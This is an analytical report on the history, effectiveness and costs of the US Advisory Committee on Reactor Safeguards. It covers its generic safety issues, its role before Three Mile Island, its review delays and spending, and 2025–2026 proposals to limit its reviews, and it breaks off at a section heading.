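
Some problems affected every large water-cooled reactor, and no single applicant could settle them. At first the committee marked these problems in its letters on individual plants. As they accumulated, it instead used a standard paragraph, writing that the staff and the applicant should deal with "other problems" from earlier letters "as suitable approaches are developed." This saved space, but anyone who wanted to know which problems were still open at a plant had to search the older letters.

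The committee published its first full list in December 1972. ACRS's *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1972) counts 25 items as resolved and 22 as pending. These are some of them:

| Problem | Status in December 1972 |
|---|---|
| How much fuel emergency diesel generators need | Resolved: enough for seven days |
| Brittle steel in pressure vessels | Resolved by AEC rules, one of them still a proposal, and the engineering code |
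| Running one reactor while building another beside it | Resolved, but nobody had written up the position yet |
| Loose parts inside the vessel | Pending: detectors looked promising |
| Cold emergency water cracking a hot vessel | Pending: needed tests on irradiated steel |
| Adequacy of emergency core cooling | Pending: studies under way |
| Control rods failing to shut down the reactor after an ordinary fault | Pending: the applicants had supplied data, but nobody had finished evaluating it |

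"Resolved" meant that the staff and the committee had reached a conclusion or agreed on a policy, not that every plant had made the change. Requirements could differ with a plant's site and age. The list covered only problems that the committee had raised in its letters on particular plants. No item dealt with a molten core breaking through the containment, the subject of the letter that the committee held back in 1966. The closest items were on emergency cooling and the partial melting of fuel. A later list, NRC's *Appendix B. Applicability of NUREG-0933 Issues to Operating and Future Reactor Plants*, has an entry on melted cores, but that entry comes from the plan the agency drew up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

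One objection to the list is that it let the AEC approve plants while important safety questions were still open. The committee answered that it and the staff would consider the pending items case by case until they found a general solution. The alternatives were to make one applicant solve a problem for the whole industry or to stop licensing, and the members had seen no need for a moratorium in 1965. But each new permit added a plant that might later need expensive changes, which made a strict solution harder to adopt. The committee also added new items to the list in its second, third and fourth reports, between 1974 and 1976, and it was on its sixth report by November 1977, according to ACRS's *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1977).

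Calling an issue resolved could also be misleading. According to *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), plants had not applied some solutions the NRC had adopted as long ago as 1978. Steam generator tubes had ruptured at six plants since the agency declared that problem resolved in 1988. POGO also said that problems with the emergency sump, which collects spilled cooling water so that pumps can send it back to the core, had come back four times after the NRC closed the issue. If debris clogs the sump, the pumps may not get enough water. The first item on the committee's 1972 list of resolved problems was whether emergency pumps would have enough pressure at their inlets.

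## What the letters changed and what they missed

The committee came back to the sump problem years later. According to Nuclear News, its members were the first to warn that chemical reactions in the spilled water could clog the pumps' screens further, and that a bigger screen, though harder to clog, might let through more fiber and cause trouble downstream.

Hossein Nourbakhsh, who wrote that account, is the senior technical adviser in the committee's support office. For several early cases, Bowen and colleagues rely on a longer report of his and on the history by David Okrent, the former member. Much of the evidence for the committee's successes therefore comes from people who worked on it or for it. They may well be right, but the letters didn't always cause the changes that followed them. The regulatory staff may have wanted the same change, or the company may already have been planning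 it.

### Piqua, Connecticut Yankee and Malibu

In 1959 the committee reviewed a small reactor planned for Piqua, Ohio, that would produce 48 megawatts of heat and use an oil-like organic liquid as its coolant instead of water. An organic coolant can run hot without high pressure, so a designer might think a light containment is enough. A reactor of this size with no containment needed an exclusion radius of 2.2 miles under the distance formula of Teller's committee. That is about 15 square miles of land, which a small town could hardly set aside.

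The committee wrote that it could not consider the project to "be without undue public hazard" unless the plant had a more substantial containment, and the applicant agreed to build one. The link between the committee's letter and the design change is about as clear here as in any of these cases, because the committee made its approval depend specifically on the containment. Bowen and colleagues do not report whether the regulatory staff had also asked for a more substantial containment.

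Connecticut Yankee, which the committee reviewed in 1964, was about thirty times as powerful. The committee worried about control rod ejection, in which the housing around a control rod breaks and the pressure inside the reactor shoots the rod out. The fuel around it suddenly loses its neutron absorber, and the power there can surge before the other rods drop in. The committee's report was the first to require a study of this accident. Designers of large water-cooled reactors later dealt with it either by limiting how much any single rod affects the chain reaction or, in boiling water reactors, by adding a mechanical restraint. The committee clearly raised the problem early, but it is less clear how much of the later redesign resulted from its work, since the manufacturers had to work out the solutions and would have had their own reasons to avoid wrecking a core.

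In another 1964 report, the committee reviewed a reactor proposed at Malibu, 29 miles west of Los Angeles, and considered for the first time what a tsunami would do to a plant after a major earthquake. The consultants disagreed about how high the water might rise. The applicant said the containment would survive flooding up to 50 feet above sea level, but the committee also wanted the emergency power supplies placed high enough and waterproofed. Opponents of the plant won their case, largely over earthquakes, and it was never built. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the same weakness the committee had identified in its Malibu report, and three reactors melted down.

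### Emergency planning

In 1966 the committee complained that planning for accidents had received too little attention. Experts had trusted the containment to hold, so there had seemed little to plan for. The AEC responded with a study and eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans in a new appendix to its licensing rules.

This change affected far more plants than the containment at Piqua did, but it is harder to credit to one letter because it took years and the growth in reactor size would have pushed the AEC the same way. It was also incomplete, since in 1979 the NRC still had not applied its stricter emergency planning requirements to plants already in operation. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman and a former member of the safeguards committee, told Congress that the agency had to balance safety against cost. The congressional committee that heard him found that the upgrade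 would not cost the utilities much.

### The AP1000

Westinghouse applied for approval of its AP1000 design in March 2002. The AP1000 was a more powerful version of the AP600, which the committee had reviewed in 1998, so the members concentrated on what Westinghouse had changed to get the extra power. They discussed the design at 19 meetings and found that most of their earlier conclusions still applied. In March 2004 they sent an interim letter on the areas that needed more analysis. The regulatory staff proposed ways to resolve each one, and in July the committee wrote that all its concerns had been met.

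The dated letters show that the committee got the extra analysis it asked for. It is harder to tell whether the plant became safer as a result. Bowen and colleagues write that Westinghouse updated the design accordingly, but they don't name a part that changed.

The committee also reviewed a technical objection from an academic at Duke University. It decided the values Westinghouse had used were cautious enough, so nothing changed, but the critic got an answer from experts who did not work for the company.

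### Palisades

The Palisades plant in Michigan shut down in May 2022, supposedly for good. Its owner, Holtec, then decided to restart it, which nobody had tried with a permanently closed American reactor. The main problem was the steam generators, in which thin tubes separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that drives the turbine. During the shutdown, Holtec had lost control of the water chemistry. Inspections found damage in 1,032 of the 16,438 tubes, about 6%. Holtec repaired damaged tubes by lining them with metal sleeves.

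ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) called the NRC's restart process sound. But the committee was concerned that conditions at Palisades "may have increased the incidence of stress corrosion cracking," in which metal under tension slowly cracks in corrosive water. Holtec was about to forecast the condition of the steam generator tubes to set the date of the next inspection. The committee called it "essential" that the forecast allow for this uncertainty, and it advised inspectors to be especially vigilant while the plant ran with its existing steam generators. It did not ask for a formal reply.

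Holtec had to produce the forecast and the staff had to review it with or without the letter, so the letter could at most have made both more careful. At least one member had raised concerns about the tubes, and Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes the restart, later accused the committee in *ZOMBIE NUKES?!* of "capitulating to Holtec and NRC staff." The accusation is too harsh, because the letter warns about cracking. But the letter's main text mentions no disagreement among the members and sets no condition for Holtec to meet before restarting.

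The committee promised to follow the restart, according to ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025), and it did. An ACRS transcript records a later session on the tube forecast. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC ACRS to Discuss Palisades' Degraded Steam Generators* (2025) dates the session to December 4 and reports that members were considering written comments from Arnie Gundersen, an engineer working with the restart's opponents. He had warned that a tube might burst soon after startup.

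### Before Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. The backup supply did not work either, because somebody had left its valves closed. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water poured out through it.

The operators judged how much water was in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that was connected to the cooling system and had a cushion of steam at the top. While the relief valve on top of this tank was open, the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators thought there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. For more than two hours they did not realize there was a leak, and much of the core melted. An NRC bulletin issued that April listed the misleading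 level among six failures behind the damage.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island, found that the safeguards committee had come close to identifying the problem in 1976. During the operating license review for Unit 2, the committee recommended further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant went into commercial operation. The regulatory staff called this a generic issue, which allowed the NRC to license the plant two years later without settling it. The committee had helped establish this practice with its own list of generic items.

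An operator would not have learned what to do about a rising water level from a general request to study unlikely accidents. But there were also more specific warnings, and the committee received some of them.

| When | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut off the emergency water | An NRC publication listed it as a "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators did |
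| Late 1977 | Jesse Ebersole, a committee member, asked about misleading level readings during the review of Pebble Springs, a plant planned for Oregon | The questions went to an applicant that had not built anything yet |
| 1977 to 1978 | Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who also advised the committee, analyzed how the level could rise while the reactor lost water | The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC had the analysis, but nobody alerted the utilities |
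| 1978 to 1979 | An NRC inspector raised the Davis-Besse operators' mistake | He got nowhere for about five months and reached two commissioners a week before the accident |

Michelson worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility where Ebersole had also spent his career. Both understood that a very small leak can be more confusing than a large one. A large leak empties the system quickly and sets off every alarm, while a small one leaves enough pressure and water for steam to form in unexpected places. The pressurizer can then look full.

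Davis-Besse had the same type of reactor as Three Mile Island, made by Babcock and Wilcox. The event there began almost exactly like the later accident, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* by Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor that day. An article published by the American Nuclear Society notes that the safety analysis for Three Mile Island did not cover very small breaks, and that a stuck relief valve makes the plant behave quite differently from the breaks it did cover. Davis-Besse had demonstrated this 18 months before the accident, so the article is too generous to the people who reviewed the design when it adds that this was unknown at the time.

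Ebersole's questions failed to reach operators mainly because the committee reviewed one application at a time. The answers to his questions about Pebble Springs covered only that plant. In January 1978 an NRC official warned colleagues that operators might misread the water level, but those colleagues were reviewing new plants, and nobody passed the warning to plants already running. The Kemeny Commission found that the issue had come up at several levels of the NRC and "fell between the cracks."

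The committee could have written a general letter to the Commission, as it had done on pressure vessels, but it does not seem to have written one about Ebersole's question. It might have been hard to get colleagues to sign such a letter. The NRC required applicants to analyze accidents that began with a single failure, not two independent ones, and it gave little thought to how operators and equipment worked together. It did not class the relief valve as important to safety because a second valve behind it could stop the flow, and it did not class the second valve as important because the relief valve was in front of it.

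The committee did not put this point in writing until ten days after the accident, when ACRS's *Interim Report on Recent Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station* (1979) told the NRC that operators would find a small leak combined with other faults "very difficult" to understand and control. In the 1980s the committee moved much of its attention from the design and construction of plants to how utilities ran them.

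### What the Kemeny Commission wanted

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, as it stood, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. It described the safeguards committee as the only body independent of the NRC staff that regularly reviewed safety questions, and it found several weaknesses:

- The committee had no firm guidelines or procedures.
- It generally met only once a month, and not for long.
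- Its members were part-time and had a very small staff, so they relied heavily on the NRC's staff to follow up their concerns.
- Members tended to concentrate on their own specialties, which made the review fragmented.

The last of these fits the accident well. A valve specialist, an instrument specialist and an expert on operator training could each have judged their own part of the plant acceptable. Forty years later, the committee still began its NuScale review chapter by chapter.

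*Commission Recommendations*, the part of the report that proposed remedies, called for replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. It wanted to keep the safeguards committee and strengthen it. The members should stay part-time, because their independence and quality "might be compromised by making them full-time federal employees." These were the other recommendations on the committee, with what came of them:

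| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A stronger staff, able to do independent analysis, with particular attention to public health | The support staff shrank from 33 to 23 between 2014 and 2023, and no member in 2025 came from public health |
| No duty to review every license application | Congress kept the duty, which was still in force in spring 2026 |
| A legal right to join hearings on the applications it chose to review, raise any safety issue and require a formal answer from the agency | Not in the law, although the staff normally answer its letters in writing |
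| Permission for any member to testify at a hearing, without being subpoenaed in cases where the member had not volunteered to appear or submitted a personal statement | Not in the law |
| Similar rights when the agency writes rules, including the power to start a rulemaking on a generic issue | Partly adopted in 1981 |

The Kemeny Commission meant these proposals to work together, so that the committee would no longer have to review every application but could press harder on the cases it chose. According to the NRC's *Strengthen the Role of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee agreed in January 1980 that its role should be stronger, and the NRC planned to ask Congress to end compulsory review. Congress made no substantial change. In April 1981 the NRC amended its own rules so that the committee could take part in rulemaking on safety issues. The committee can recommend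 a new rule, and the NRC must respond in writing within 90 days but can reject the recommendation.

Two recommendations not specifically about the committee might have helped it just as much. Under them, the agency would set deadlines for resolving generic issues and any safety issue left open when it licensed a plant. In 1976 the committee had set its own time limit, the start of commercial operation at Unit 2, but the NRC did not have to meet it. With a binding deadline, the staff could not have put the matter off simply by calling it generic.

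The Kemeny Commission also proposed a separate oversight committee of up to 15 people, including state governors and members of the public, to report to the president and Congress at least once a year. It would have examined whether the agency and the industry were dealing with safety problems at all. The experts who reviewed applications had neither the time nor the authority to do this.

### Counting recommendations

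According to the committee's own annual report for fiscal 2023, the NRC had fully implemented, or planned to fully implement, about 85% of the committee's recommendations from that year. The agency had partly implemented the rest or planned to.

That could mean the advice was good, or that the committee asked for little, or only for things it knew the staff would accept. The figure includes promises, and Bowen and colleagues do not report how many the NRC later kept. The figure also depends on what counts as a recommendation. One of the four recommendations in the NuScale letter was that the staff issue their own safety evaluation, which they wanted to do anyway. Advice to inspectors to stay vigilant is nearly as easy to accept. If such items count as much as a new containment building, a committee can score well by asking for little. The 1965 letter on pressure vessels, among the most important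 the committee ever wrote, would score about 50%, because the staff acted on only one of its two requests.

The NRC can issue an early site permit, which approves a location before a company applies to build a reactor there. The agency has issued six since 2000, and the committee recommended a change in only one, for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The committee wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River. The staff asked the company for more information and analysis and put the results in their final evaluation.

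Only one of the six reviews produced a recommendation, but five of the six sites already had nuclear plants, so the NRC knew them well and there was less to find. Six cases are also too few to support a general conclusion. If each review had the same chance of producing a recommendation, one in six would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%.

A review can also be useful when it recommends no changes. The committee advised the NRC to issue construction permits for Hermes and Hermes 2, two reactors planned by Kairos Power, and wanted no changes to the staff's evaluations. But it identified novel features and related problems that the company would have to address before applying for operating licenses. A company can fix a problem much more cheaply before pouring concrete than afterward, yet these reviews would add nothing to a count of changes.

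The committee's newer working methods make counting harder still. In 2025, when it was reviewing a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower wanted to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming, members informally gave the staff their preliminary questions and comments before the subcommittee meetings. The staff could then answer them or make sure someone was ready to. If the staff or the company fixes something at that stage, the committee has no reason to mention it in the final letter.

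### Deterrence and the missing comparison

Companies may also fix problems because they expect the committee to ask about them. An engineer who knows that outside experts will question a weak valve in public has a good reason to replace it before the company applies. The regulatory staff have a similar reason to double-check their evaluation. None of this leaves a record, because the weak valve never appears in an application and the committee never writes about it.

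Deterrence makes the number of recommendations almost impossible to interpret. A committee that applicants fear would have little to recommend because they would submit careful applications, but a committee that reads carelessly would also recommend little because it would miss most problems. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by comparing a company's early designs with the one it submitted and asking the engineers why they made each change. But companies guard early designs as trade secrets, and engineers may not remember their reasons or may prefer to take the credit.

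There were almost no unreviewed power reactors to compare with similar reviewed ones, because the law required the committee to review every application. License renewals come closest to an exception, since their review is required by NRC rules rather than by law. By July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 renewals, all of which the committee had reviewed. After the executive order of May 2025, the agency exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois from this review.

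Two plants can't settle the question, and even a large group would take a very long time if the outcome were serious accidents. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting its core in a given year, and the committee's review cuts this in half. A hundred reactors running for 20 years would have an expected total of 0.2 meltdowns without the review and 0.1 with it. Most likely neither group would have any, so a researcher would see no difference even though one group was twice as safe.

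Lesser problems, such as faulty equipment that inspectors find after a plant is licensed, are common enough to compare between reviewed and unreviewed plants. But the comparison would be fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If an agency skips review for the plants it considers simplest, those plants will probably have fewer problems anyway, and the review will look useless or even harmful.

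## What the review costs in time and money

The committee's costs are better documented than its benefits, because the NRC publishes the dates of its main licensing steps and the committee reports its spending. Bowen and colleagues used these records, and interviews with current and former members, to estimate what the committee's reviews had added to the licensing of new reactors since 2000, and concluded that they had not significantly lengthened the process. As a former NRC chairman, Meserve may be inclined to defend the agency's procedures, but readers can check the published dates themselves.

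### How to measure the delay

The paper measures the time from when the regulatory staff issue their advanced safety evaluation report to when the committee publishes its letter. It treats this interval as the minimum time that the committee adds, because the staff usually wait for the letter before they publish their final report.

The true delay is sometimes shorter, because the staff can do some of the remaining work on their report while the committee deliberates. Other parts of the licensing process may also finish later than the safety evaluation. On average, the NRC issued early site permits 11.5 months after the staff's final safety report, since it also has to complete an environmental review and any hearings. If the environmental review is running late, a faster committee letter doesn't get the permit issued sooner.

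In other cases the true delay is longer than the measured one. Subcommittees often meet before the measured period starts, and the staff and the company have to prepare for those meetings while the evaluation is under way. For two projects, South Texas and North Anna, the committee wrote interim letters on drafts that still had open questions. The measured period also ends with the committee's letter, although the staff may need to do more analysis to answer it.

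The time estimates also leave out reviews of standard designs, which can be the committee's longest. The review of NuScale's first design took 40 meetings, none of which are in the estimates. Several companies in the sample wanted to build the AP1000, which the committee had already reviewed separately, so the figures for their licenses don't include most of the work on the reactor itself.

### Sixteen approvals

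The sample has six early site permits, eight combined licenses and two construction permits. A combined license lets a company build a plant and later run it under one approval. The table gives averages for the first two types. The total times for the two Hermes reactors are calculated from the shares that Bowen and colleagues report.

| Approval | Advanced report to letter | Accepted application to approval | Committee's share |
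|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (6) | 2.4 months | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licenses (8) | 2.5 months | 85 months | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | 3.1 months | about 24 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 1.4 months | about 14 months | 9.8% |

Grand Gulf, the Mississippi site where the committee wanted a clearer account of explosions on the river, raises the average for the site permits considerably. The averages imply that the committee's letter took about six months there, or 16% of the licensing time. At the other five sites it took 1.6 months on average, or 3.5%.

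The share for Grand Gulf rises to 24% if it includes the 3.7 months between the letter and the staff's final report. Most of that time would probably have passed without the committee's recommendation. At the other five sites, where the committee had recommended nothing, the staff took 2.7 months on average to publish, and 5.2 months in one case. The recommendation itself may therefore have added about a month.

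The combined licenses show even more clearly that the wait after a letter is a poor measure of the committee's effect. The staff published their final report on the Fermi 3 project in Michigan 1.9 months after the letter, although the committee had raised four issues. They took 7.6 months for William Lee in South Carolina, where the committee had made no recommendations. The paper gives 10.9 months as the average wait for all eight projects, but its figures for the individual projects average only 4.3 months.

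The amount of work also varied so much that an average would be of little help to a company planning its schedule. North Anna, Turkey Point and William Lee each needed only one or two subcommittee meetings, for a total of 12 to 17 hours. All three used designs that the committee had already considered for an earlier plant. South Texas, where a company wanted to build two reactors, needed 22 subcommittee meetings, but that review produced findings useful beyond South Texas. The staff agreed with the committee that existing guidance did not cover a problem with fire hazard analysis, and that they should update their review plan on turbine rotors.

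The 85-month total is also a problem, because it includes delays the applicants caused. Dominion, the utility behind North Anna, applied in 2007 with one type of reactor, switched to another in 2010 and switched back in 2013. Such changes lengthen the total, which makes the committee's share look smaller even though its review is no faster.

The committee spent less time on the Hermes 2 construction permit than on the average combined license, but its share of the review was more than three times as large because the NRC handled the rest of the application so quickly. Hermes and Hermes 2 share a basic design, and subcommittee time fell from about 53 hours for the first to 19 for the second. The staff published their final report on Hermes 2 two days after the committee's letter, so they had evidently finished nearly everything else and may have been waiting for the committee. Both Hermes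 reactors are test reactors, which face less strict standards than power plants, and a company can get a construction permit before it has completed its design. Reviews of operating licenses for new types of power reactor will probably take longer.

From these averages, the authors estimate that skipping the committee's review might shorten licensing by 3% to 11%. They say the shares for site permits and combined licenses include the staff's responses, but the numbers match only the time up to the committee's letter. The staff took another 1.4 months on average to answer letters on combined licenses, and including that time would raise the share from 2.9% to 4.6%.

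The percentage will also rise if the NRC speeds up everything else. If the agency decided on a combined license in 18 months, a letter that took 2.5 months would account for 14% of the time. That helps explain why the committee became a target when the government set "aggressive licensing timelines," in the words of the NRC's November 2026 announcement, reprinted by Newsroom America.

### What a letter costs

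The committee publishes its total spending but not the cost of each review. Bowen and colleagues found figures for four fiscal years. The last column shows the spending divided by the number of reports.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Meetings, including subcommittees | Reports | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $6.0 million | 71 | 30 | $200,000 |
| 2017 | $6.3 million | 72 | 29 | $217,000 |
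| 2020 | $5.5 million | 55 | 30 | $183,000 |
| 2023 | $5.4 million | 57 | 22 | $245,000 |

The average cost per report was highest in the year the committee spent the least. It spent almost the same in 2020 and 2023 but wrote eight fewer reports in 2023. Most of the money goes to salaries, and federal staff alone accounted for 73% of spending in 2023, so the committee can't save much in a quiet year. Likewise, canceling one report would not save the NRC $200,000 unless it also cut or reassigned staff.

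The paper also uses the range of $183,000 to $245,000 as a rough estimate of the cost of a whole committee review, which is too low for a large one. By the paper's count, the committee wrote 27 reports on NuScale's first design. At the four-year average of $209,000 per report, that review would have cost about $5.6 million. The true figure could be well above or below that, since some reports covered a single technical method and others the whole plant.

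### The hours nobody recorded

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained in July 2025 that the committee's reviews were lengthy and often repeated the staff's work. It called them "a high administrative burden on the industry for low safety value."

The dates don't support the first part of the complaint very well. For most of the sixteen approvals, the letter took a few months of a process that lasted years. Older figures don't support it well either. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The committee had to review every application in both years, so compulsory review alone can't explain the increase. Over the same period, the number of hearings with major opposition rose from one a year to nine, and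 the regulatory staff had far more applications than they could handle.

The complaint about the burden is harder to judge because no public figures exist for the time companies spend preparing presentations, traveling and answering questions. The regulatory staff also have to prepare, and the NRC bills applicants for that time. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues asked the NRC how many hours its staff had charged to dealing with the committee on recent construction permits, and the agency replied that it did not have that level of detail. Bowen and colleagues think these hidden costs may equal or exceed the committee's own budget.

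A rough calculation for Hermes shows why. Suppose 20 people from the company and the regulatory staff attended all 53 hours of subcommittee meetings, and each spent three hours preparing for every hour of meetings. At $83 an hour, about what the committee's support staff cost in 2023, those 4,240 hours of work would cost $350,000, well above the committee's average cost per report. With ten people and one hour of preparation per meeting hour, the cost would be $88,000. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between these figures.

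The committee has reduced some of this work itself. After eight recent license renewal reviews, it dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee's session, which cut the time companies and staff spent with the committee by two-thirds. It also let applicants attend online.

### The savings the NRC expects

The NRC's November 2026 rule ends the committee's automatic review of license renewals and its three-yearly review of the agency's safety research. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports the savings the agency expects. Each of 85 future renewals would take 87.5 fewer hours of review and cost $23,000 less in travel. Ending the research reviews would save 73,100 hours, worth $16.1 million. These are secondhand estimates of future savings, so they are weaker evidence than the committee's past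 spending.

The 87.5 hours is only about two weeks' work for one person, but Gayed calls the renewal reviews a bottleneck. Even a short task can hold up a license if it has to wait for a monthly meeting. However, the committee has sometimes reported on a renewal after the staff had published their final evaluation, so the staff did not always have to wait.

The travel figure looks high. The committee spent about $380,000 on travel in 2023, or $6,600 for each of its 57 meetings, and its members usually cover several subjects on one trip. The NRC may be including applicants' travel, but applicants can now attend online.

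The saving across all 85 renewals would be about 7,400 hours, roughly a tenth of what ending the research reviews would save. Most of the expected labor saving is therefore unrelated to how quickly a reactor gets its license. The research total also depends on the number of years it covers. If it covers 20 years, for example, it comes to nearly 11,000 hours per research review, or more than five people working full-time for a year.

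At the $220 an hour implied by the research estimate, a renewal review would cost about $19,000 in labor and $42,000 with travel. This is about a fifth of the committee's average cost per report. Renewals are simpler than most of its work, and the average also includes salaries and overhead that the NRC would still pay if it dropped a renewal review.

Only the committee's total spending is well measured. The dates of its letters are also reliable, but nobody can tell from them how much sooner a license would have come without the review. Figures for the cost of a single review are rough estimates, and those for the time companies and regulatory staff spend on it are mostly guesses. Bowen and colleagues want the committee to estimate its charges for each type of review, and the NRC to publish the hours its staff spend on committee reviews. The NRC would first have to ask employees to record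 those hours separately. A new panel could require such records from the start, which would be much easier than reconstructing the hours later.

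## Which applications the panel should have to review

A panel that records its hours could work out which reviews are worth the time, but someone would still have to decide which ones to skip. The 1957 law required the committee to review every application for a power reactor. Since 1961, officials and companies have proposed letting it skip some, and their proposals differ mainly on who would choose.

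### Too many small changes, 1961

The AEC interpreted the 1957 law as covering changes to permits and licenses as well as new applications. Builders often had to change their plans during construction, and even a minor edit to the technical specifications, which set a plant's operating limits, legally counted as an amendment. In 1960 Senator Anderson ordered another study of the AEC's licensing, partly because of the committee's growing workload. The AEC's staff also wrote a study, and Bowen and colleagues summarize both.

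The Joint Committee's staff found that applicants had to satisfy the AEC and then present the same material again to the safeguards committee. If that committee attached conditions to its approval, the applicant had to show both the committee and the hearing examiner that it had met them. The staff wanted the safeguards committee to see only significant, novel or difficult problems, but noticed that no technically qualified body was responsible for deciding which problems those were.

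The AEC's staff wanted to skip the committee's review whenever they found no substantial new safety issue. In the remaining cases, the committee would wait until the staff had finished their analysis, get most of its information from them, and let applicants speak only to clarify points. The staff had sensible reasons for this plan, as the committee's members had other jobs and the staff had become more capable since 1957. But the staff would have chosen which cases the committee reviewed and most of the evidence it saw. Under these rules, the committee could hardly have questioned Westinghouse directly about core melting, as it did in 1966.

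### What Congress changed in 1962

Congress held hearings in April 1962 on a bill to make the review of amendments optional. Frank Gifford, the committee's chairman, thought nobody could yet judge the safety effects of even fairly small changes. He wanted the committee to have the chance to review all substantial ones, though not to study "the thread of every nut and bolt." His worry proved justified when a small part added during construction later caused the Detroit accident, although the committee might have missed the part too.

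William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric's atomic business, wanted to go further than the bill and let the committee decide whether to review an application and whether to limit itself to particular questions. General Electric stood to gain from fewer reviews, but Kennedy did not want the AEC to choose which applications to review. He argued that the committee was meant to be a check on the AEC's staff, and that people would doubt that check if the staff could decide when to use it.

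Commissioner Loren Olson expected little to change in practice. The AEC would keep sending the committee every amendment, because it got "a little something extra" by letting the members sort through them. The committee would no longer have to write a formal report when an amendment obviously raised no significant safety issue.

The law that Congress passed that August required less committee review than the practice Olson described. The committee had to review an amendment only if the Commission considered a review advisable, so a later Commission could stop sending amendments without breaking the law. The committee still had to review new construction permits and operating licenses. Congress made no other substantial change to these parts of the law until 2026.

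### Two bills, a year apart

In the early 1970s, applications were arriving much faster than before, and the AEC asked Congress to end compulsory review. Its 1974 bill, H.R. 13484, would have let the commissioners decide which permits and licenses the committee reviewed. After Congress split up the AEC, the new NRC sent a different proposal in 1975, introduced as S. 1717 and H.R. 7002. It would also have ended compulsory review, but it would have let the committee choose which applications to review. Congress adopted neither proposal.

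The NRC may have been willing to let the committee choose which applications to review because it no longer had to promote nuclear power, although the timing alone doesn't prove this. Four years later, the Kemeny Commission also wanted the committee to have that choice.

Most of the recent proposals would return to the 1974 approach. They come from members of Congress, the government's Idaho National Laboratory, the Nuclear Energy Institute and several policy groups in Washington.

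| Proposal | What the committee would review | Who would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 bill | Selected permits and licenses | The Commission |
| 1975 bill | Selected permits and licenses | The committee |
| ACRS Reform Act of 2024 | Novel issues or significant safety concerns | The NRC |
| Nuclear Innovation Alliance | Novel and safety-significant issues | The NRC |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Referred cases only | Probably the Commission |
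| Nuclear Energy Institute | Everything except combined licenses for approved designs | Nobody, since the law would draw the line |
| Energy Innovation Reform Project and Center for the National Interest | New and novel applications | Not stated |
| Bowen and colleagues | Whatever the committee thinks needs review, with a focus on novel issues | The committee |

The Idaho proposal would delete the whole section of the law that makes review compulsory. That section also contains the duty to publish the committee's reports on applications, so the proposal would remove that duty too, perhaps unintentionally.

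### Executive Order 14300 and two license renewals

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules. The order also cut the committee to its legal minimum and directed it to focus on licensing issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy." It did not define either word or specify who would apply them.

An executive order cannot repeal a law, so the committee still had to review applications for new power reactors. The NRC could more easily drop reviews that only its own rules required, such as those of license renewals. A reactor's first license typically lasts 40 years, and the owner can then apply to renew it for 20 years at a time. The NRC's rule on renewals, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, required the committee to review every renewal application.

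The NRC exempted the Perry and Clinton plants while this rule was still in force. Its regulations allow exemptions in special circumstances, and it reasoned that the order was a special circumstance because following it was in the public interest. The same argument would have worked for any renewal, since it didn't depend on the condition of either plant.

Bowen and colleagues think it is bad practice for a regulator to keep exempting itself from its own rules. But they agree that most renewals no longer need the committee, because the NRC has approved dozens of them and has well-established guidance. They suggest changing the rule so that the committee reviews a renewal only for a particular reason, such as a technical concern or unusual public interest. The committee would have the final say. Bowen and colleagues are a little less sure about extensions from 60 to 80 years, where experience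 is limited, but they have seen no difficult new issues so far.

### The Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), or H.R. 9613, would change the law so that the committee reviews an application only "if the Commission specifically requests" it. Representative Diana Harshbarger introduced the bill on July 9. The committee would also need a request to advise on reactor hazards or proposed safety standards. Members could suggest a review but not start one. The NRC would still have to publish the committee's reports on applications, but it would not have to publish suggestions it rejected or explain why it rejected them.

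Two other changes would give the Commission more control over the members. It would appoint the committee's chairman, whom the members now elect. It could also appoint a member to a third four-year term only if it found a compelling need.

Under the July text, the committee should also focus, as far as practicable, on issues that relate directly to reactor design, are significant for safety, are novel, and have not been the subject of earlier committee action. This is much narrower than "novel or noteworthy," because an issue should meet all four conditions. The last condition could also discourage the committee from checking whether a company had fixed an earlier problem. For example, the committee might not have checked whether NuScale's second design had dealt with boron dilution.

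The House passed a version of the bill in November 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If the enacted version includes the words "if the Commission specifically requests," the committee will have a legal duty to review an application only when the Commission asks, so the Commission will select the cases. The order's instruction to cut the committee to its legal minimum would then allow the NRC to cut it to almost nothing.

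### The NRC's November rule

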